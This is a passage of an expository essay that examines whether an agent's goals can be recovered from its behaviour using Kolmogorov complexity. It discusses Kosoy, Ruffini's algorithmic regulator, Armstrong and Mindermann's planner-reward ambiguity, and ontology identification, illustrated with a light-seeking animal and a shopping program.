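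In the version with limited resources, a measure C replaces K. C is the length of the policy's program plus the memory the policy needs and the logarithm of the time, both for running and for any computation beforehand. Suppose C is 1,000 bits each for the goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior, and at least 1,000,000 bits for every policy that plays as well as a given program. The program's goal-directed intelligence is then at least 1,000,000 − 1,000 − 1,000 = 998,000 bits.

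The light-following animal scores low by this standard. "Go to the light" is a complete policy of about 100 bits, and it serves the goal of being in the light better than the animal does. Stating the goal takes about as many bits, so g can't be more than a few bits. The goal-as-model method finds the animal's goal easily, but under Kosoy's definition the behavior is too easy to count. The chess program is the opposite case, because its goal is short to state but acting on it takes an enormous search.

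The two approaches therefore share only a penalty for complex goals. Sophistication measures the complexity of the simplest model that allows a short description of a record, while Kosoy's definition measures how complex a policy must be to match the agent's success. Kosoy's definition applies to a whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so we can't calculate it from a record alone.

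Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, its goal can be determined from the policy alone. If two pairs of utility function and prior both gave the policy a high score, then the best policy for one pair would also score nearly as high as possible on the other. Kosoy later came to think the formal statement was false, though a different version might be true. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy still maintains that behavior can reveal a utility function, disagreeing with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that it essentially cannot.

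### The algorithmic regulator

Control theory has a similar question about devices such as thermostats: does a device that controls a system well have to contain a model of the system? Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, treats it with Kolmogorov complexity. A world W and a regulator R are two deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, and the world produces an output string x. To measure the regulator's effect, Ruffini compares this run with one in which the regulator sends only a constant signal. The gap

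Δ = K(output with the regulator off) − K(output with the regulator on)

is positive if the regulator makes the output simpler. A thermostat that keeps a room near one temperature produces a more regular temperature record than a heater left off.

Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, that is, if

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

is positive. The main theorem gives every pair of programs a prior probability that halves with each bit of length, and then bounds its probability given the output:

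P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof has three steps.

1. Given x, the probability of a pair is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), because a longer pair has a lower prior and x is certain once the pair is known.
2. By the definition of M, we can replace K(W, R) with K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. The world program alone can produce the output of the run with the regulator off, so K(W) is at least the complexity of that output, up to a constant.

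Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes a small M exponentially unlikely, and therefore that a successful regulator very probably carries information about the world. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't imply this conclusion. Suppose the world prints a million bits of noise unless it receives a mute signal, and the regulator always sends that signal. The gap is about a million bits, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits with the world.

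The theorem gives this pair a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). But any pair with such a complex world gets a probability that low, no matter how much its regulator knows, because the pair can't be shorter than the world. The published version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), explains that the probability is based only on the run with the regulator on. A silent run points to a simple world. Once we also know about the million bits of noise, the mute button is about as probable as any explanation can be. A regulator would need to contain the noise only if it had to cancel each bit before seeing it.

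An appendix by Ruffini gives related counterexamples for single runs. In one, the world multiplies its result by the regulator's signal, so a regulator that sends zeros makes the output all zeros. We learn that the world contains this multiplication, but the calculation before it could be anything. Ruffini proposes using the probabilistic theorem to avoid such cases.

Another of Ruffini's theorems states that the difference in complexity between any two strings determines the ratio of their universal probabilities, up to a constant factor. The output with the regulator on is therefore about 2^Δ times as probable as the output with it off. Ruffini describes the regulator as behaving as if its goal were to minimize the complexity of the output. The paper calls this a representation, not a mechanism, because the regulator need not compute any complexity.

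This "as if" goal is the same for every regulator. Let the output be a list that records, for each trial, whether the animal ended up in the lit arm. If a constant signal always sends the animal left, the list is as random as the lamp and takes 10,000 bits to describe. The real animal's list takes about 2,900 bits, which leaves a gap of roughly 7,100. An animal that avoided the light on 9,500 trials would produce the same gap. The gap shows that the animal's choices depend on the light, but we need a model of the choices to tell whether it follows the light or avoids it.

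The paper uses Kolmogorov's structure function to introduce regulation, and describes a regulator with more model bits as moving down the function's curve. The theorems use only total complexity and shared information, so they don't involve the size of the regular part.

The published version also proposes a way to decide which part of the world is the agent, a step we have taken for granted. It suggests drawing many candidate boundaries around parts of a system, measuring the gap for each, and identifying the parts with the largest gaps as the agents. The boundary is obvious in the maze, but it may not be for a cell in a tissue or a pattern in a simulation, and a different boundary would change which bits count as observations and which as choices.

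## Does the regular part contain the goal, or something else?

The regular part of the light-following animal's record matches its goal because the goal is short, the mistakes have no pattern, and nothing depends on what happens inside the animal. If we change any of these features, the regular part can leave out the goal or include much more than the goal.

### A long goal can end up in the index

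Suppose a shopping program chooses between two products on each visit to a store. Its goal is a list of a million preferences with no pattern among them, one for each pair the store might offer. Over 20 million visits, each pair comes up about 20 times, and the program always follows its list. If the offers are already known, describing the choices takes a million bits for the list and perhaps 100 bits of instructions for using it.

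The regular part need not contain the list, which most people would call the program's goal. Because the program runs quickly, the set of all quickly computed strings can serve as a model of its choices, and the list then becomes part of the index. An even simpler model, the set of all records in which the program makes the same choice every time a given pair comes up, also puts the list in the index.

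| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program with its list | 1,000,100 | 0 | 1,000,100 |
| All quickly computed records | 150 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,250 |
| All records with consistent choices | about 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,100 |

The regular part is therefore something like "choose consistently" and contains nothing about any product. A million arbitrary tastes belong to the random part, just as a million coin tosses would.

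We can force the list into the model by allowing only models that consist of a goal and a number of deviations, as in the previous section. If a candidate goal then gets one preference wrong, about 20 choices become deviations, and locating them among 20 million takes about 424 bits. Dropping the whole list would require about 19 million bits of slack. But the list is in the model only because we required in advance that the first part of the code be a goal. The regular part of the same record is 1,000,100 bits with that requirement and 100 bits without it.

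Another reply is to limit the observer's computing time, as epiplexity does. This excludes the clocked interpreter, but it doesn't move the shopping list into the regular part. A short, fast program can give each side a probability of one half the first time a pair appears, then predict the same choice whenever the pair recurs. Its code for the record is within a few bits of the length of the code that contains the list, and the list is still in the random part. A time limit helps only with goals that no short program can learn as easily from the record, such as a chess player's way of judging positions.

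A time limit can also add structure to the model that isn't in the agent. At low computing budgets, the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on a cellular automaton seemed to learn its moving patterns rather than the short rule behind them. Similarly, a time-limited observer's model of a simple agent may consist largely of the observer's own shortcuts for predicting it.

### Errors, knowledge and limits can be regular too

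When the animal's 500 lapses have no pattern, they go into the random part, and we can call them mistakes. If they instead fall on every twentieth trial, and a clause saying so takes 20 bits, the rule "go to the light, except on every twentieth trial" reproduces the entire record in about 120 bits with no deviations. "Go to the light" with 500 deviations takes 2,958 bits. At any slack below about 2,838 bits, the method therefore returns a goal that includes the trips to the dark. But the record would be the same whether the animal wants to inspect the dark arm now and then or loses concentration after 19 trials.

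Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways. They mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Methods that treat every mistake as noise can't account for such errors and mistake them for preferences. Someone who oversleeps before every morning appointment would appear to want to miss them.

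The regular part also contains what an agent knows. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival, or it may just be bad at following a scent. If it does this consistently, the regular part will include the habit in either case.

Physical limits can keep a goal out of the record. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone's record is a long run of "stay", which takes only a few bits to describe. Adding a craving for cheese would make the description longer. Leaving the craving out seems right for a stone, but a paralyzed mouse would produce the same record, however hungry it was.

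A measure of goals therefore has to separate wanting something from being able to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, compute the best behavior those capabilities allow, and compare it with what the agent does. For the animal, we could add a second task, in which the dark arm holds food. If the animal now goes to the dark arm except on every twentieth trial, the lapses probably have nothing to do with light. The description length also supports this, because stating the lapse rule once for both tasks, as "do the opposite on every twentieth trial", saves about 20 bits compared with attaching an exception to each goal, and every further task saves about 20 more.

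This is the best available reply, but it relies on assumptions that don't come from the code length. To measure a capability, we have to assume that the agent is trying to succeed at the controlled task, which is a claim about its goal. Tasks can also have things in common that aren't limits, such as hunger, which may affect an animal's choices in every task.

### One policy fits many goals

Suppose we have a model that captures all of an agent's regular behavior, including its regular errors. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether we can divide this behavior into a goal and a way of pursuing it. They represent the goal as a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Behavior reveals only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward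 function produce the same policy.

The table gives four such pairs for the rule "go to the light".

| Pair | What the animal values | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | light | takes the option it values most |
| Indifferent | nothing | goes to the light regardless of what it values |
| Conforming | doing whatever the rule prescribes | takes the option it values most |
| Negated | darkness | takes the option it values least |

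We might expect simplicity to favor the ordinary pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't do so by more than a small margin.

1. Start with the simplest pair that produces the policy. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", yields the policy itself.
2. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent pair or the conforming pair. For the conforming pair, it sets the reward to 1 for any action that the policy prescribes and to 0 for any other.
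3. These pairs are therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest one, where c is the length of the instructions.

Describing the negated pair takes only two instructions beyond the original, one to reverse the sign of the reward and one to reverse how the planner uses it, so any pair, however sensible, has a negated twin of nearly the same complexity. The constant c depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol code and all the others have very long codes. They call a language reasonable if c is small.

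If c is 20 bits, all four descriptions of the animal take between 100 and 120 bits, and each leaves the same 2,858 bits for the lapses. So the regular part is about the same size whether the animal loves light, hates light or has no preferences. Changing the reference computer can also produce differences at least as large as these 20 bits.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the pairs all predict the same behavior. In the previous section, moving the walls of the maze let us distinguish a fixed route from the goal of reaching the lamp. But no arrangement of walls can distinguish an animal that seeks the lamp from one that hates it and always does what it likes least.

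The method in the previous section avoided this ambiguity only because it had already chosen a pair. Its candidate goal is a program that reads the observations and prints the ideal choices, so the candidate is a policy. Matching that policy to the agent's regular behavior gives the conforming pair, in which the agent values whatever it regularly does. The trips to the dark on every twentieth trial therefore counted as part of the goal.

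#### How far the result goes

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is substantially more complex than the others. They argue that it has to specify how far behavior falls short of the agent's interests in every situation. For anchoring, this would include why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and people, and that a person's judgment of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

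This part is less certain than the theorem. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. If a brain works by estimating values and then choosing among them, the shortest program for its behavior might do the same. The indifferent and conforming pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program. Even so, the sensible pair would be shorter by at most c bits, which is too little to rely on.

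A similar construction is possible in physics. We can write the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, or do the reverse, using a few extra bits. The usual division between laws and initial conditions is still useful to physicists because it lets them predict what would happen under other conditions, and experiments can test many of these predictions. The division into planner and reward can't be tested this way, because all the pairs make the same predictions and differ only in which actions count as failures.

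Penalizing long running times doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy, so it remains among the simplest. The conforming pair also remains among the simplest if the planner can read the reward's source code. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the standard examples, but a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and conforming in the rest could still meet the requirement.

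In a discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter plays down the negated pair by comparing preferences with temperature. We can assign larger numbers to hotter objects or to colder ones, and simplicity hardly favors either scale, but the objects are just as hot either way. Similarly, the commenter argues, a planner that minimizes a negated reward is only another notation for one that maximizes the original. This is a good answer to the problem of signs if we have an independent way to tell which direction is "more preferred". We can find out which of two objects is hotter by checking which one warms the other, but for preferences we need an assumption such as "agents usually choose what they value". The indifferent pair is also more than a change of notation, since it implies that the animal has no preferences.

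Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough, given sufficient data. If so, we could get the policy from the regular part and use the assumptions to divide it into a reward and a way of planning for it, but the assumptions can't come from the record.

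### A set has no labeled parts

Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

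If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could probably tell what her goal is. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

The models in algorithmic statistics have no such internal structure to inspect. A finite set is a list of possible records, and two different programs can print the same list. Suppose the lamp in the maze is always warm. Then an animal that seeks light with 500 lapses has exactly the same possible records as one that seeks warmth with 500 lapses. Both goals give the same set, with the same complexity and the same index for the animal's record, and nothing in the set identifies the goal as light or warmth. A test with a cold lamp would separate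 these two goals, but others would remain, because each experiment can rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to test. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or keep it for later.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong concerned the same gap. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) seeks a way to find the same object, such as a diamond, in two different models of the world. This problem, called ontology identification, matters for AI because a system that models only atoms can't follow an instruction to protect a diamond unless something connects diamonds to atoms. In the comments, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested the Kolmogorov structure function and noted that algorithmic statistics can describe one string with two different models.

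Q Home replied with the example of a long video of dogs. The structure function yields programs that generate sets of videos, one of which contains this video. One of these programs might simulate physics atom by atom, so that the dogs are stable clouds of atoms. The structure function doesn't help us find the clouds. Comparing the videos doesn't help either, because we are looking for the dogs in the program, not in its output. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a very good question and suggested further reading.

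The same problem arises if we replace "dog" with "goal". A model of a person's behavior that simulates every neuron may predict the person's choices perfectly, but we would still have to find what the person wants among billions of simulated cells. If we use the shortest program as the model instead of the set, the model at least has parts. But the shortest program has no redundancy, so its text looks random, and we have no reason to expect one stretch of it to be the goal.

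We can avoid the search by allowing only programs with a prescribed internal structure. For example, we might require a program to contain a separate list of the things the agent values. Q Home proposes a similar restriction for objects, in which the parts of a program must resemble simple patterns in sensory data, such as smooth and continuous movement. Q Home argues that if a simple program describes dog-shaped patches of pixels, then a program with a very similar structure describes the physical things that cause them, and finding the dogs in that program is easy. The argument is informal, and Q Home acknowledges that making it precise won't be trivial. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that something simple in an AI's internal representation may be complicated in a human's.

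If we prescribe a program structure with a slot for the goal, we know where to look for it, but a program that must contain a list of valued things will have one even if the agent doesn't. Another option is to search the agent itself for a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who train classifiers on a neural network's internal activity to detect whether the network is goal-directed. This method uses information that a behavior string doesn't contain, and it depends on whether the classifier generalizes from the examples that the researchers chose to call goal-directed.

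### A short function that says nothing about wants

Describing something with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, doesn't guarantee that the function represents a goal. *Consequentialists*, an essay that sets out the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of agency, proposes that something is an agent to the extent that a simple utility function predicts its behavior. The essay holds that the only utility functions that fit a rock are trivial ones that reward exactly what the rock did, and that no simple one predicts much.

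A commenter objected that a simple function can compress a system's behavior without revealing much about the system's goals. The example was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. We could probably find a fairly concise energy function, about as complex as the network's weights, such that minimizing it amounts to running the network. But this function would be about weights and activations, and we would learn little from it about what the model's characters want. The commenter expected the same of approximate functions that are shorter than the whole policy.

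Nobody in the exchange constructed such a function, so the example is a conjecture, but simpler cases support the point. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a shape with less area than any nearby shape. "Minimize the area" is a very short function that predicts the film's shape on any frame, and it has the form of a goal. It passes the test we used for the animal, because one statement covers many frames, yet few people would say that the film wants a small area.

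The essay has another criterion that excludes the film. It describes agents as things that accumulate resources. In its example, a rock does nothing with a hundred-dollar bill placed on it, while an agent would use the money or at least resist losing it. This criterion depends on how a system responds to opportunities, not on description length, so we would have to add it to the two-part code. It also doesn't identify the goal. Money is useful for almost any purpose, so a record of an agent collecting it tells us very little about what the agent will spend it on.
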